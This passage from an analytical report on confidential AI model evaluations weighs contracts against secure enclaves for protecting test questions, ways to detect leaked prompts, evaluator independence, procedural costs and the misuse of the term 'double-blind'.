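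Google's staff see less of a problem with the existing arrangements. Isaac and colleagues write that no-logging rules and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential", and present the enclave as an improvement on a system that works. Contracts cost less than enclaves and need no special hardware. They can also cover things enclaves cannot, such as what an employee says after leaving. Charnock and colleagues list such legal safeguards already used in other industries, including non-disclosure agreements and written rules of engagement.

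The disagreement depends largely on whether a breach would be detected. A bank that leaks an auditor's file may leave evidence that a court can examine, but a prompt that reaches a training run slightly raises the model's score, which looks the same as progress. Isaac and colleagues offer no evidence that the promises have held, and evaluators can't collect any from outside. The evidence that companies break confidentiality agreements is also weak, because the best-known contamination studies examine public benchmarks, which developers can absorb from the web without breaking any promise.

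An evaluator that relies on a contract can make breaches easier to detect by inventing a fact, mentioning it in a few of its questions and nowhere else, and later checking whether the developer's newer models know it. If they do, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but their not knowing it would be only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a model can learn from a question without remembering every detail in it.

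Contracts seem adequate when a leak would only make a test less useful and the evaluator can replace its questions each year. They are harder to justify when a question is itself dangerous or when a government's decision depends on one threshold. In those cases, the evaluator bears the consequences of a breach and may never learn that it happened.

Some people argue that evaluators should publish their methods so that others can check the quality of their work. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, but think an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without exposing their tests, and that evaluators could publish more in fields that matter less for national security.

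The other objection is that developers know their models best and can help evaluators who share their plans. After an audit by ARC, now called METR, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this acceptable for the sake of independence.

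This reply works better for a multiple-choice test than for a search for dangerous abilities. A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the evaluator prompted the model badly, and the people who trained the model are best able to notice this. The parties could work together openly on public practice tasks to get the best performance out of the model, then do a sealed run on the secret tasks.

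### Whether procedure is the main obstacle

Trask and colleagues argued in 2026 that computing overhead no longer holds these tests back, and that the main obstacles are legal agreements, code review and the coordination they require. They cite the 2024 rehearsal, in which human work took up 96% of the time.

That percentage depends on the size of the test, which used five rows and a tiny model. The running example of 1,000 questions takes about 82 minutes on an ordinary GPU with a model of 8 billion weights. If the parties again needed 27 minutes to agree on the code, that step would take a quarter of the total time. Review takes longer if the code changes often. Ten revisions at 27 minutes each would take four and a half hours, and the code that runs an AI agent is far longer than the code for a simple benchmark.

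The Gemini tests also suggest that engineering is still an obstacle. Their most serious gap, the hidden inference code, remained because rewriting the code was too much work. The model also ran on a single GPU, and moving to many machines with encrypted connections would take more engineering work.

Their broader point is still plausible. OpenMined describes years of work on problems that academic research has largely ignored, such as getting two organisations to communicate without opening new holes in their firewalls, or keeping their systems compatible when they update software at different times. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to arrange safe access, and that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once. They suggest that companies follow common evaluation standards, so that there is less to negotiate, and appoint one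 person to coordinate each test.

Neither pilot measured the legal work. An evaluator planning a test would want to know how many weeks the contracts took, how many people reviewed the code and whether a second test with the same partner went faster. Singapore's test followed AVERI's and used the same model and software, so the two could have been compared, but the technical report gives no timings for either.

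Trask and colleagues want to reduce the effort to something like the browser padlock that the 2024 participants asked for. A padlock shows that a connection is encrypted and leads to the site named in the address bar, but many fraudulent sites have one. A similar symbol on a benchmark score could easily hide the details that matter most. The Gemini tests would probably have qualified for it, even though Google signed the attestation and kept part of the code private. A more useful label would name the companies that the evaluator still had to trust.

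### What "double-blind" means

Calling the 2026 tests "double-blind" can also mislead. Unlike graders in a double-blind drug trial, AVERI's graders knew whose answers they were judging. Google and AVERI also knew each other's identities, unlike authors and reviewers in double-blind peer review.

Google and OpenMined use "double-blind" in a narrower sense, to mean that neither side can see the other's secret. A reader who knows the medical meaning may wrongly assume that the tests controlled for bias in the marking. Trask and colleagues use "mutual secrecy" in places, and Bucknall and colleagues call the same goal "mutual privacy". Either term describes the tests more accurately.

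Mixing in another model's answers would also make such a test blind in the medical sense. The enclave could shuffle the answers and hide which model wrote each one until the graders had finished. The comparison model could be an open one, so no second developer would have to take part, but the evaluator would pay for twice as many answers and twice as much grading.
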